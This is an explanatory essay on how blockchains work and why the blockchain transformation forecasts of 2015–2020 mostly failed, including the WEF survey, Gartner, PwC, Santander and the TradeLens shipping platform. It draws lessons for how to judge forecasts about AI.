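# Why blockchain transformation forecasts failed and what that implies for AI forecasts

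## How a blockchain works and what kinds of forecast are compared

A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers each keep a copy and agree on every addition by a fixed rule, so no single bank or office has to keep the record. The launch of Bitcoin, a digital currency, made the technology widely known in 2009. Between about 2015 and 2022, consultancies, analysts, investors and international bodies forecast that blockchains would transform finance, trade and government within a decade or so. Most of the forecasts whose dates have passed were far too high. Similar organisations now forecast that AI will transform many of the same areas. Whether the failure of the blockchain forecasts is a reason to doubt the AI forecasts depends on what blockchains do and on what exactly people predicted.

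### One payment, step by step

Anyone can copy data, so a payer can try to spend the same digital coin twice. The usual remedy was a central mint that checked every payment. In the 2008 paper *Bitcoin*, someone writing as Satoshi Nakamoto objected that the whole money system then depends on the company that runs the mint. Nakamoto proposed announcing every transaction publicly, so that a payee can see whether the payer has already spent the coin. The hard part is getting thousands of strangers' computers to agree on the order of transactions.

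In an example The Economist used in October 2015, Alice pays Bob in bitcoin. Her wallet, the software that holds her secret key, signs a message transferring the bitcoin and broadcasts it to the network. Each computer that receives the message verifies the signature, checks its own copy of the record to confirm that Alice has the money, and passes the message on. Specialised computers called miners then gather Alice's payment and others into a block.

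Any miner may propose the next block, so the network needs a way to pick one. Bitcoin uses a puzzle based on a hash function, a calculation that turns any data into a string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, changing one digit gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the data. The miner puts an arbitrary number into the block's header, hashes the header, and repeats this with other numbers until the result falls below a target.

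Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) ran a simplified mining puzzle on old hardware for *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Finding a hash that began with six zeros took 10,730,896 guesses and 54 seconds. Seven zeros took 934,224,175 guesses and 78 minutes, partly through bad luck, since each extra zero makes the search only sixteen times longer on average. Anyone can check the answer with a single calculation. Bitcoin resets the difficulty every 2,016 blocks so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. The winning miner receives new bitcoin, which in late 2015 meant 25 bitcoin worth about $7,500. The other computers then check the block, add it to their copies of the chain and start on the next one.

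The links between blocks then protect the payment. Each block's header contains the hash of the previous block's header. If Alice alters the old entry, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next block, so everyone can detect the tampering. To get the network to accept her version, she would have to solve the puzzle again for that block and every later one, and then overtake the rest of the network, because the computers always accept the longest chain.

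Nakamoto calculated that if honest miners hold a share *p* of the computing power and an attacker holds a smaller share *q*, the chance that the attacker ever makes up a deficit of *z* blocks is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*z*</sup>, which shrinks fast as *z* grows. The attacker can also build a head start in secret. Even so, if the attacker holds 10% of the power, Bob can reduce the risk to below one in a thousand by waiting for five further blocks. If the attacker holds 30%, Bob needs 24 blocks, or four hours, and at 45% he needs 340, which takes more than two days. An attacker with half the power or more eventually catches up however long Bob waits, but can only take back his own payments, since he cannot forge other people's signatures. Bitcoin's security therefore depends on honest miners continuing to spend money on machines and electricity, and the new bitcoin pays them to do so.

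### Public and permissioned blockchains

Bitcoin is a public blockchain, which means anyone may join, read the record and compete to add a block. A permissioned blockchain admits only a chosen group, usually companies that know one another. *On the Origins and Variations of Blockchain Technologies* (2018) calls a permissioned blockchain private if one organisation controls it and a consortium blockchain if several do.

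Strangers need the puzzle because a cheat could otherwise outvote everyone with invented identities. Companies with signed contracts can expel or sue a cheat, so permissioned blockchains can usually skip the puzzle, run faster and do without a currency of their own. But, as Yaga and colleagues point out, the owner or consortium can replace any number of blocks, and where a single company decides who may add blocks, everyone else has to trust that company. The result is close to a shared database with strict rules about who may write to it.

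Banks wanted private ledgers. By October 2015, UBS, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and 22 other banks had invested in R3, a start-up whose first task was to design a standard for such ledgers.

### Tokens, smart contracts and stablecoins

A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. Bitcoin is one. Other tokens represent something outside the blockchain, such as a bond, a share or a quantity of gold. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Issuers typically back it with reserves, but some tried to hold the price steady by algorithm without full reserves. TerraUSD is the notorious example.

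Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain. The idea dates from 1994, when Nick Szabo defined the term, but Bitcoin supports only simple ones. In its white paper, Ethereum (2014) proposed a public blockchain with a full programming language, so that users could write whatever rules they liked for holding and moving tokens. (Ethereum used a puzzle like Bitcoin's until 2022. It then switched to proof of stake, in which users lock up tokens for a chance to add the next block.)

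All the computers that run a smart contract must get the same result, so the program cannot look anything up and works only on the data that a transaction passes to it. For example, The Economist described an invoice that pays itself when a shipment arrives. Some person or sensor has to report the arrival, and the blockchain cannot verify the report. Engineers call this the oracle problem.

Users can also sometimes override the code. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a smart contract on Ethereum and took about $50 million. A clear majority of users agreed to move to a new version of the record in which the money went back to its owners. The rest kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

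### The promise

Most dealings between strangers involve a third party. In Schneier on Security's *Blockchain and Trust* (2019), the security expert Bruce Schneier describes four kinds of trust from Kevin Werbach's 2018 book. People may trust each other directly, trust the state to enforce their contracts, trust an intermediary such as a credit card company to make the deal safe, or trust a distributed system such as a blockchain.

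The forecasts grew out of the hope that parties who did not trust each other could share one record without a bank, registry or platform between them. The Economist began its account with Mariana Catalina Izaguirre, whom police in Honduras evicted in 2009 from the house where she had lived for three decades. She held an official title to the land, but the registry also listed another owner. Honduran politicians later asked an American start-up for a prototype land registry on a blockchain. The appeal was that a clerk could no longer quietly change an old entry. A clerk could still add a false new entry, though, and The Economist conceded that such registries, unlike bitcoin payments, require some trust in whoever stores the data.

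Banks had a duller problem. Each keeps its own ledger, and squaring one ledger with another could take several days and tie up capital.

Others expected far more. In *Blockchain* (2017), a press release for a white paper by Don and Alex Tapscott, the World Economic Forum announced that the technology could soon bring a new era of the internet, more disruptive than the current one. Billions of devices would exchange value "without the need for trusted third parties". Joseph Lubin, a co-founder of Ethereum, told the NEXT technology conference in 2018 that blockchain should "disempower intermediaries". NEXT's organisers recall the line ruefully in their *We were wrong about blockchain. We’re making the same mistake with AI* (March 2026).

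### From Bitcoin to the collapses of 2022

Ethereum's first block appeared on July 30, 2015. Bitcoin's price rose in two booms, from about $250 that August to a peak of $69,000 in November 2021. *Crypto shocks and retail losses* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2023), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, tracked more than 200 trading apps in 95 countries. It estimated that they gained around 100 million new users during the price rise of late 2017 and around 500 million during that of early 2021. These figures count people who downloaded an app for buying and selling tokens, not banks or land registries running on a blockchain.

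The fall accelerated in May 2022, when TerraUSD dropped from one dollar to almost nothing in a few days. The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) describes how the losses spread. Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund with money in TerraUSD, failed. Celsius, a lending platform that had about $935 million in TerraUSD and a linked savings scheme, froze withdrawals on June 12. Voyager Digital, which had lent Three Arrows nearly $680 million, froze them on July 1. Both filed for bankruptcy in July. In November, customers withdrew 37% of their funds from the exchange FTX in under a week, and it also went bankrupt.

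Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's token, lost around three quarters of their value over the year, but Cornelli and colleagues found little discernible effect on financial conditions outside crypto. Two American banks that served crypto firms, Silvergate and Signature, closed or failed in 2023, but most of the damage stayed within crypto. If much of the world's finance had run on blockchains by then, a crash of that size should have hurt far more people who owned no tokens.

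### AI, and three kinds of forecast

Current AI forecasts mainly concern large language models and the agents built on them. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next unit of text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, so that it can work through a task with many steps. Older machine-learning systems that flag card fraud or score loan applications are also AI, but few of today's large forecasts depend on them.

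Forecasts about a technology come in three kinds, which arguments about hype tend to run together.

A **capability forecast** is about what the technology will be able to do. In 2015 Bitcoin could handle about seven transactions a second, while Visa handled 1,736 in America, and The Economist expected that faster connections would allow bigger blocks. An AI capability forecast might be that a model will be able to teach a pupil algebra or write a program that passes its tests. A trial can settle such a forecast if the forecaster has specified the trial.

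An **adoption forecast** predicts how many people or firms will use a technology, and how much they will use it. The Economist reported that the Nasdaq exchange would soon record trades in privately held companies on a blockchain-based system. NEXT lists the knowledge of a doctor or lawyer for anyone with a phone among the promises of AI. That promise would become an adoption forecast if it included how many people will consult such a service, and by when. An adoption forecast can be checked by counting, though people can disagree about what counts as use.

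An **impact forecast** predicts a technology's effect on output, jobs or society. Santander, the Spanish bank, estimated that shared ledgers could cut the industry's costs by up to $20 billion a year by 2022. NEXT predicts that AI will transform work that people can check against an objective standard, such as code or document sorting, while decisions on hiring and lending will stay with humans because somebody must be accountable for them. Impact forecasts are the hardest to resolve because that requires estimating what would have happened without the technology. Vague wording adds to the difficulty, as "could" and "up to" make Santander's figure compatible with any saving from nothing to $20 billion.

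Impact requires adoption, and adoption requires capability, but neither follows automatically or quickly. Manufacturers had electric motors for decades before they reorganised their factories around them, a precedent The Economist cited in blockchain's favour in 2015. A forecaster can therefore be right about a technology's capabilities and badly wrong about its impact. For the same reason, a poor record on one kind of forecast is weaker evidence about the other two.

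### The argument from analogy

The case for discounting AI forecasts starts from the record of blockchain forecasts. Venture investors, consultants, bankers, conference speakers and bodies like the World Economic Forum said that blockchain would remake whole industries. They knew the engineers, had money to spend on research and could watch the early projects up close, but they were wrong, and most of them overestimated it. Random errors would have been too low about as often as too high, so the record suggests a fault in how these people form or publish their forecasts, whether because they gain from optimism or because they mistake investment for use. The same kinds of people now make the same kinds of claims about AI and have just as much to gain, so on this argument their claims should carry little weight.

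This argument is about the forecasters, so it does not require AI to resemble blockchain. NEXT's organisers call AI the more substantial technology, with more genuine adoption, and a defender of the argument can accept this. If the forecasters would have predicted much the same thing whether or not the technology was going to succeed, their predictions are not evidence either way, and anyone who wants to know what AI will do needs evidence that does not depend on them.

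## What was forecast for blockchain and what happened

Between 2015 and 2020, the World Economic Forum, Santander, the research firm Gartner, and the accounting and consulting firm PwC published blockchain forecasts that each gave a number and a date. Several of those dates have passed. The dates are usually clear, but it is often unclear what should be measured to decide whether a forecast came true.

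### A tenth of world output

The boldest number came from a survey that a World Economic Forum council ran in March 2015. The council asked executives and experts in information and communications technology when each of 21 "tipping points", moments when a technological change reaches mainstream society, would occur. Respondents chose a date for each, from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", or answered "never". The council received 816 responses and published the results that September in *Deep Shift* (2015).

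One tipping point was blockchains storing 10% of global gross domestic product (GDP), which 57.9% of respondents expected by 2025. Of the other 20 tipping points, only the first AI machine on a corporate board had a smaller share, at 45.2%.

The Forum also gave an expected date of 2027, two years later than the date by which most respondents expected the change. The 57.9% is the share of respondents who answered ten years or less. The expected date is later because it is a weighted average that includes the people who chose 20 years or more.

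The Forum left everyone who answered "never" out of that average. If half the respondents had chosen 2025 and the other half "never", the expected date would still have been 2025. The Forum disclosed this, but CoinDesk's contemporary report, *World Economic Forum Survey Projects Blockchain 'Tipping Point' by 2023*, presented the dates as the Forum's own projections and did not mention the exclusion.

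The meaning of "stored" is unclear, because GDP measures a year's production, which cannot be stored in a ledger. CoinDesk wrote at one point that a blockchain would store 10% of GDP, and at another that bitcoin and the blockchain would account for 10% of it, which is a different and much larger claim. The best clue is a comparison by the Forum that CoinDesk quoted. The Forum put the total worth of bitcoin at around $20 billion, or about 0.025% of a world GDP of around $80 trillion, so it was dividing the market value of tokens by a year's output.

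The Forum's starting figure was also wrong. Between 14 and 15 million bitcoins existed in 2015, and at roughly $250 each they were worth less than $4 billion, about a fifth of that figure.

The same division works for later years. Crypto prices fell fast in early December 2026, after large technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. The Express Tribune's *Crypto market value plunges below $2tr* (2026) reported that the whole market was worth less than $2 trillion for the first time since September 2024. It was worth $1.88 trillion on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Crypto Market Capitalization Falls 2.84% to $1.88 Trillion* (2026), and $1.718 trillion a day later, according to Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026). The later figure was nearly $2.7 trillion below the peak of autumn 2025.

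The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* gives world output at market exchange rates as $118.2 trillion for 2025, $126.3 trillion for 2026 and $131.9 trillion for 2027. The IMF has since raised its 2026 figure to just over $128 trillion, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026).

| Date | Value of crypto assets | World output that year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
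| 2015, in the Forum's figures | $0.02 trillion (bitcoin only) | $80 trillion | 0.025% |
| Autumn 2025, at the peak | about $4.4 trillion | $118.2 trillion | 3.7% |
| December 4, 2026 | $1.88 trillion | $128 trillion | 1.5% |
| December 5, 2026 | $1.72 trillion | $128 trillion | 1.3% |
| Needed to reach 10% in 2027 | $13.2 trillion | $131.9 trillion | 10% |

The 2025 forecast therefore failed by the Forum's own measure, even at that year's peak. The 2027 date has not passed, but meeting it would require crypto assets to rise nearly eightfold in about a year, to three times their record value. That is not impossible, since crypto prices have multiplied before, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

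### Why the ratio flatters blockchain

The Forum's measure is also a poor one because it compares a stock, the value of all tokens at one moment, with a flow, GDP, which adds up over a year. A household with $40,000 in the bank and an income of $80,000 a year does not save half its income, because most of the income goes on rent and food and the savings may have taken 20 years to build up.

A fair comparison would compare stocks with stocks or flows with flows. The world's land, houses, shares and bonds are worth several times a year's output. If they were worth five times as much, crypto assets on December 5 would have come to less than 0.3% of their value. The flow comparison would need the value of the goods and services that people paid for on blockchains in a year, excluding the much larger sums that traders exchanged with each other. It would measure the use of blockchains in the economy,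 which is what most readers of "10% of GDP" must have had in mind.

The ratio can also jump without anyone producing or recording anything more. If stock exchanges moved the ownership records of a tenth of the world's listed shares onto a permissioned blockchain, the ratio would come close to 10% within a day, and the companies would make the same goods as before. It can fall just as quickly while the records stay the same. Berkowitz reports that crypto assets lost $203 billion in the 24 hours to the morning of December 5, with bitcoin falling about 10% in half an hour. That lowered the ratio by roughly 0.16 percentage points.

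Most of the market's value is in bitcoin and ether, which are not claims on anything outside their own blockchains. On December 6 bitcoin made up 54.8% of the market and ether 10.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Gains 11.83% as Crypto Market Value Climbs to $1.71 Trillion* (2026). The remaining tokens were worth about $0.6 trillion, or less than 0.5% of world output, and they include dogecoin and others with nothing behind them. The part of the world's economy that blockchains "store" in any ordinary sense is therefore smaller than 0.5% of GDP, less than a twentieth of what the Forum's respondents expected.

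The respondents' forecasts for other technologies were no better. In the same survey, 78.2% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads by 2025, 76.4% expected a surgeon to have transplanted a 3D-printed liver, and 67.2% expected people to make more journeys in shared cars than in private ones. None of this happened, so the faults of blockchain cannot fully explain why its forecast failed.

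### A tax collected by blockchain

The respondents were more confident about another tipping point, a government collecting tax through a blockchain for the first time. Of them, 73.1% expected it by 2025, and the average expected date was 2023.

The forecast comes true if one government collects a tax "via a blockchain" once, for any amount. But the Forum did not define the phrase, and the verdict depends on what it means. A town hall that lets residents pay a property tax bill in bitcoin would fit the wording. The Forum's own explanation describes something more radical, a small transaction tax built into the blockchain, so that the software automatically takes the government's share of every payment. Its example was a candidate for mayor of London who wanted to put the city's land and budget records on a blockchain, which involves no tax.

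On the loosest reading, one small office could make the forecast true while every other tax authority carried on as before, so we would learn almost nothing about government if it came true. On the stricter reading, fulfilling it would have been an important change. The 73.1% cannot be scored without deciding which reading the respondents were answering, and they probably did not all have the same one in mind.

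### Gartner's business value

In a press release dated June 3, 2019, Gartner, which advises companies on which technology to buy, forecast that the business value added by blockchain would grow to slightly more than $176 billion by 2025 and exceed $3.1 trillion by 2030. This implies growth of about 77% a year from 2025 to 2030.

On October 23 of the same year, in a release about a new book by two of its analysts, Gartner repeated its forecast of $3.1 trillion for 2030 but forecast half of it, $1.55 trillion, for 2025. That was nearly nine times the June figure, and Gartner did not mention the discrepancy.

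Nobody outside Gartner could have told which of the two releases was right, because neither defined business value. For example, a supermarket chain might spend $2 million on a blockchain to trace its lettuce and save $3 million on recalls, when an ordinary shared database would have saved it $2.8 million. The blockchain's business value could be the $2 million that the blockchain supplier earned, the $3 million saved, the $1 million left after paying for the system, or the $200,000 that the database could not have saved. All four are defensible, and the largest is fifteen times the smallest. Even PwC, a competitor, had to guess, suggesting in 2020 that other firms' larger numbers "may refer to total business revenues".

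Gartner was no clearer about what counts as a blockchain. In October it listed five elements: distribution, encryption, immutability (nobody can alter old entries), tokenisation and decentralisation. It called most projects of the time "blockchain-inspired", meaning they had only the first three elements and often were still controlled by one organisation. A month earlier, Gartner had written that most industries would see no real business value without tokenisation and decentralisation. So it is unclear whether savings from blockchain-inspired projects count towards the forecast.

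Whether the $176 billion forecast came true depends on what counts as business value. Blockchain beat it about 25 times over in 2025 if the market value of tokens counts, but the total might be very little if it includes only what firms saved beyond what a database would have saved them. Because the forecast is compatible with both results, it cannot be wrong, and it was never of much use to companies deciding what to build.

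In the September release, Gartner also forecast that blockchain would have a transformational impact on business across most industries within five to ten years. That window runs from 2024 to 2029, so it is still open, and "transformational" has no measure either. Gartner's accompanying survey figures are more concrete. Sixty per cent of chief information officers expected some adoption of blockchain within three years. In banking and investment services, nearly 18% had adopted it or said they would within twelve months, and nearly 15% more expected to within two years. These are statements of intention, but readers can compare them with what similar firms later did. Only 7.6% of the officers surveyed called the technology game-changing, a much less enthusiastic view than that of Gartner's analysts.

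### PwC's boost to GDP

PwC's *Time for trust* (October 2020) forecast how much blockchain would add to world GDP. In 2019 prices, its figures were $66 billion in 2021, $422 billion in 2025 and $1.76 trillion in 2030, which would be 1.4% of world GDP.

PwC's economists first interviewed specialists inside and outside the firm to list the uses of blockchain that could realistically exist by 2030. They then estimated how much each important use would raise the productivity of firms that adopted it, drawing on published research, forecasts from the market research firm ABI Research and their own analysis. Finally, they fed these productivity gains into a computable general equilibrium model, which represents the economy as a set of linked markets and calculates how cheaper production in one industry affects prices, wages, investment and trade in the others.

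The last stage is standard economics, which makes the result look more rigorous than the earlier stages justify. A general equilibrium model can calculate what follows if a given number of retailers adopt blockchain and become a given amount more productive, but it cannot test whether they will. Specialists in blockchain or other emerging technologies supplied the uses, and people who had spent years on the subject were unlikely to suggest that it had hardly any.

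PwC described its blockchain forecast in three ways that amount to different claims. On an early page of the report, its economists "expect blockchain to boost global GDP by US$1.76 trillion". The press release, *Blockchain technologies could boost the global economy US$1.76 trillion by 2030* (2020), uses "could" instead. The note on method at the back of the report calls the whole study a scenario of what could happen if uptake and quality "develop as expected". Yet the level of detail suggests great confidence. PwC estimated that blockchain would add $2 billion to Luxembourg's GDP by 2030 and enhance 6,600 jobs there.

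PwC attributed more than half of the money it forecast to provenance, which means tracking goods and proving where they came from. Provenance accounted for $231 billion of the $422 billion forecast for 2025 and $962 billion of the total for 2030. It is also the use most affected by the oracle problem, since a person or a sensor has to report every step of a product's journey. Payments and financial instruments, where blockchains had already found users, came second with $105 billion in 2025. Identity, contracts and loyalty schemes made up the rest.

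Like other impact forecasts, PwC's forecast of a $422 billion effect in 2025 cannot be checked directly. The amount is about 0.36% of world output that year, too small to detect in the statistics. The IMF's estimate of world output for 2026 rose by about $1.7 trillion between April and October, four times PwC's figure, and changes in exchange rates and prices can easily account for a revision of that size.

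However, PwC also forecast adoption, and its GDP figures depend on that forecast. Its economists expected the majority of businesses to be using blockchain in some form by 2025, after which the benefits would rise steeply. The press release called 2025 a tipping point, with adoption "at scale across the global economy". But surveys of firms found that far fewer than half were using it in 2025. If the model needed majority adoption to produce its $422 billion, that gain did not occur either. The 2030 forecast depends on the same adoption and requires the gain to quadruple in five years.

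Surveys probably did not miss much blockchain use. A PwC adviser in Hong Kong wrote in the report that most people would not realise they were using blockchain, because it would run in the background of financial services. If so, surveys would undercount it. But a bank or retailer that ran its records on a blockchain would know, having paid for it, and most of the suppliers would have good reason to announce it.

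### Cheaper banking

Santander's original estimate was that shared ledgers could save banks $15 billion to $20 billion a year by 2022 in the infrastructure costs of cross-border payments, securities trading and regulatory compliance. The estimate comes from a paper that the bank's venture fund wrote with the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the investment firm Anthemis, announced in Santander InnoVentures' *Fintech 2.0 Paper highlights the multi-billion dollar opportunity* (2015).

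This forecast has the most believable mechanism of the four. When an investor sells a bond, several firms match the two sides of the trade, work out who owes what, move the bond and the money, and look after the bond afterwards. In 2015 the trade commonly took two days to complete. If the firms shared one record instead of each keeping its own, the bond and the money could change hands together in seconds or minutes, and some of the firms in the middle would no longer be needed, saving the cost of their staff and computers.

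The weak point is the step from that mechanism to a sum of money in 2022. The estimate's footnote cites data on remittances and stock exchanges and Oliver Wyman's own analysis but gives no calculation, so a reader cannot see how much of the banks' business was supposed to have moved to shared ledgers by then. Quite a lot would have had to move, because a bank that runs a shared ledger for a few trades next to its old system pays for both, and saves money only when it can switch the old system off.

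Nobody measures the saving, which, like PwC's figure, depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the technology. But in 2022 banks still sent most cross-border payments through chains of other banks and settled most securities through the existing depositories, so distributed ledgers were not saving them $15 billion a year. The paper's statement that it was "only a matter of time" before distributed ledgers became a trusted alternative had no date.

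### Who doubted it in time

Some analysts expected the delay. In *Predictions 2018*, the research firm Forrester contrasted the irrational exuberance of the press and vendors with the view of people working on blockchain projects inside companies, who agreed that large-scale deployment was not imminent. Forrester expected that in 2018 companies would begin to judge blockchain projects by the same tests as any other investment and would stop some that they should never have started. It expected projects that went live between companies to stay fairly small and to improve existing processes without reinventing them.

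Forrester's forecast gave a date but no figure. "A number of projects" could mean ten or a thousand, so under strict scoring the forecast would do no better than Gartner's. Still, Forrester got the direction right when others were predicting trillions in added value, and it explained why, which a number alone would not have done.

Forrester doubted the timetable for blockchain but had few doubts about the "true transformational potential" of blockchain networks. It quoted Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The saying is often true, but it can excuse any missed date, because a forecaster can always reply that the long run has not arrived. Anyone who relies on it ought to say how long the long run is, and Forrester did not. Schneier went further in 2019, arguing that blockchains move trust from people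 and institutions to software without removing the need for it. He was therefore questioning the predicted transformation as well as its timetable.

Gartner also deserves some credit for its warnings. It headlined its June 2019 release with a prediction that companies would have to replace 90% of their current blockchain platforms by 2021 to stay competitive and secure. Adrian Lee, a Gartner research director, said in the release that many chief information officers overestimated the technology's capabilities and short-term benefits. The $176 billion and $3.1 trillion forecasts came further down the page. A careful reader could have taken the release as a reason to delay buying, but a salesperson could have quoted the trillions without the warnings.

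About 42% of the technology executives who responded to the Forum's survey were right not to share the majority's expectation (57.9%) that a tenth of GDP would be on blockchains by 2025. The published summary did not include their reasons.

### What did grow

Crypto assets grew in value far more than most of their critics expected. All bitcoin was worth less than $4 billion in 2015. In December 2026, after a crash, crypto assets were worth $1.7 trillion, more than 400 times as much. Bitcoin bought at $250 was still worth about 173 times its purchase price at the low of $43,303 on December 5.

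The value of tokens that represent ordinary financial assets has also grown, from a small base. In May 2023, a crypto writer who goes by 0xsmac predicted that US government bonds would move onto blockchains "en masse". In *Do You Want To Be Right*, his mid-2025 review of his forecasts, he marked this one mostly right because the amount had risen about fifteenfold, from about $475 million to about $7 billion. That is still a tiny part of a market worth tens of trillions of dollars, so "en masse" overstates the change.

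Stablecoins have spread further as a means of payment. 0xsmac had forecast that they would account for the majority of transaction volume in some Latin American and Asian countries. By mid-2025 he judged that this had happened in Argentina and Brazil but not in any Asian country. The crypto market excluding bitcoin and ether was worth $0.6 trillion in December 2026, so stablecoins, which are only part of that, were worth at most about half of one per cent of world output, and probably a good deal less.

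0xsmac scored his own forecasts at about 30 out of 46, and admits some bias. He was right that regulators would approve exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin and ether, and that the big banks and brokerages would offer some crypto services. He was also right to expect little from blockchain games, despite hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. He expected a wallet app that would hide the difficulties from newcomers, but had still not seen one, and lending had not moved to blockchains as he expected. He forecast sales of 50,000 to 100,000 for a crypto smartphone that sold 20,000. He also expected the industry to have more than 75,000 developers active each month by 2024, with 25,000 of them full-time, but there were about 23,000, with 7,700 full-time.

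## Why most business blockchain projects ended

Tokens grew mostly on public blockchains, where anyone can trade. Company and government projects for freight, share settlement and land records fared worse. In many of them, an ordinary database could have done the same work faster. In others, the companies that had to share a record could not agree on who should control it.

### When a blockchain beats a database

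A few questions are enough to choose between the two, according to the procedure that Wüst and Gervais set out in *Do you need a Blockchain?*, a 2017 paper from the Swiss university ETH Zurich:

1. Does anyone need to store data? If not, nobody needs a database of any kind.
2. Does more than one party write to the record? If not, an ordinary database is faster.
3. Can the parties use a keeper whom they all trust and who is always online? If so, the keeper can check and record every change.
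4. Does everyone know who the writers are? If not, a public blockchain such as Bitcoin suits them.
5. Do the writers all trust each other? If so, they can share a database.
6. Must outsiders be able to check the record? If so, anyone should be able to read the permissioned blockchain. If not, only its members need to.

A project needs a permissioned blockchain only if it involves known companies that distrust each other and cannot use any shared record keeper. In a reply to Wüst and Gervais that reuses their title, *Do you need a Blockchain?*, Gerard (2018) called their questions "mostly good and plausible" but thought the pair were too optimistic about blockchains.

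Wüst and Gervais's treatment of banks shows how optimism can affect the answers. Banks that pay each other in one currency already trust the central bank to keep the records. Wüst and Gervais suggest that the central bank may not want to check every payment and may prefer just to license the members. The answer to question 3 is then no, and a permissioned blockchain qualifies. If the central bank is happy to run the payment system itself, the same questions lead to the opposite result.

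### A supply-chain register, question by question

PwC expected more than half of blockchain's contribution to world output to come from tracking goods. For example, a register could follow sacks of coffee from a farm in Colombia to a shop in Hamburg. The farmer, exporter, shipping line, importer and roaster would each record when a sack reached them and in what condition.

The register has to store data, and five companies write to it, so the answer to the first two questions is yes. Australian Government Architecture, which advises officials on technology, gave a similar example of a record with several writers, the shipping data that customs authorities, shipping companies and freight forwarders all use.

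The coffee register probably fails question 3. The roaster could run the database, or the five could pay a software company to do it. Wüst and Gervais think a supply chain could likely always use such a keeper. When they asked Skuchain, a company selling blockchain software for supply chains, it acknowledged that a single source of truth would be enough for most features. McKinsey's *Blockchain technology for supply chains* similarly argues that a well-managed central database can serve shipping, where the few parties know each other.

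If the five companies reject every possible keeper, the next question is whether they trust each other, since they already know each other. A person or machine that answers to one of the five has to record that a sack arrived and that the beans were dry. The other four can trust that entry only if they trust that company, however many computers hold a copy. If they do trust it, they can share a database instead of a blockchain. Wüst and Gervais say that a secure technical link between the goods and the record might change this.

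The dilemma is slightly overstated, because a blockchain would at least stop the exporter from changing a date after customers fall ill, as with the land registry proposed in Honduras. That matters in a dispute. But the companies could get most of that protection more cheaply by signing their entries and sending each other copies every night. This would also avoid a problem Wüst and Gervais found in such registers, where shared entries can reveal how much each company produces and when.

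### What agreement costs

Getting many computers to agree takes time. Wüst and Gervais estimate that Bitcoin could go from 7 transactions a second to about 66 without weakening its security, while Visa can handle more than 50,000 at peak. Permissioned blockchains are faster than Bitcoin, but a central database is faster still.

A public blockchain also has to pay miners to protect it from attack. The economist Eric Budish argued in 2018 that these regular payments must be large compared with what an attacker could gain from a single attack. Competition pushes miners to spend nearly as much as they earn. At the late-2015 reward of about $7,500 a block, an attacker who matched all the honest miners for an hour, or six blocks, would therefore spend roughly $45,000, which is little deterrent to stealing a $10 million payment. To protect payments ten times as large, the network has to pay miners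 about ten times as much every hour, whether or not anyone attacks, whereas a court can deter a large fraud without becoming ten times as expensive.

Attackers would also lose money if an attack destroyed confidence in bitcoin, because the specialised machines that miners use would lose much of their value.

The economists Christian Catalini and Joshua Gans identified two costs that blockchains can reduce. The first is the cost of verification, but only for facts already on the blockchain, such as whether someone still owns a coin. People still have to check facts about physical goods, such as what a coffee sack contains. The second is the cost of starting a network without a central company, because the network can reward early members with tokens that may rise in value. Business blockchains usually had no token, so their founders had to find other ways to persuade members to join.

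### TradeLens

Maersk, then the world's largest container shipping company, and IBM announced a joint venture in early 2018 to put global shipping documents on a shared blockchain. They launched the platform, TradeLens, that August, according to FreightWaves' *TradeLens global data-sharing platform shuttering*. It had 94 partners, including ports, customs authorities and freight forwarders, but Lloyd's List's *Maersk and IBM launch blockchain product* counted only one other shipping line among them.

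TradeLens, the shipping blockchain from Maersk and IBM, relied on Maersk's rivals to each run a computer with a full copy of the record. In October 2018, CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* described why they stayed away. Lars Jensen, a shipping analyst, recalled a conference that April at which large carriers asked who would own the intellectual property and were told that Maersk and IBM would. The heads of CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, the third and fifth largest lines, publicly dismissed the platform as unusable. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, admitted that without the other carriers "we don't have a product".

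Maersk's rivals were worried about who owned the platform, and no way of storing records could settle that. A blockchain could have assured them that Maersk was not secretly altering the records, but not that the platform's owner was neutral. The industry also already had a neutral record keeper in INTTRA, a booking service that the carriers had set up as equal owners almost 20 years earlier. Sixty shipping lines were using its ordinary software.

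Maersk and IBM replaced the joint venture with a looser collaboration and promised an industry advisory board. PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens* reports a start-up founder's view that changes in governance brought in MSC and CMA CGM in 2019. According to ABI Research, five of the six largest lines, which carried more than half the world's container volume, were on the platform by mid-2019. IBM (2021) announced in June 2021 that Hapag-Lloyd had finished connecting its systems, nearly three years after TradeLens launched.

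The rivals joined, but TradeLens still closed. A shipment needs more than a carrier. Suppose a shipment can go paperless only if its shipper, forwarder, carrier, port and customs office are all on the platform, and half of each group have joined, independently of each other. Then only one shipment in 32 could go paperless. If 90% of each group joined, the share would still be only 59%. Large ports and carriers work together, so the true share would be higher at any level of membership. But shippers would still have to keep the paper system for the remaining shipments and pay for both systems. Inna Kuznetsova, INTTRA's president, had told CoinDesk that shipping companies much preferred projects that saved money within six months to a year.

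On November 29, 2022, Maersk (2022) announced that it and IBM would close TradeLens and take it offline by the end of March 2023. Maersk said the platform had not become commercially viable because it lacked "full global industry collaboration", and did not say how much the companies had spent.

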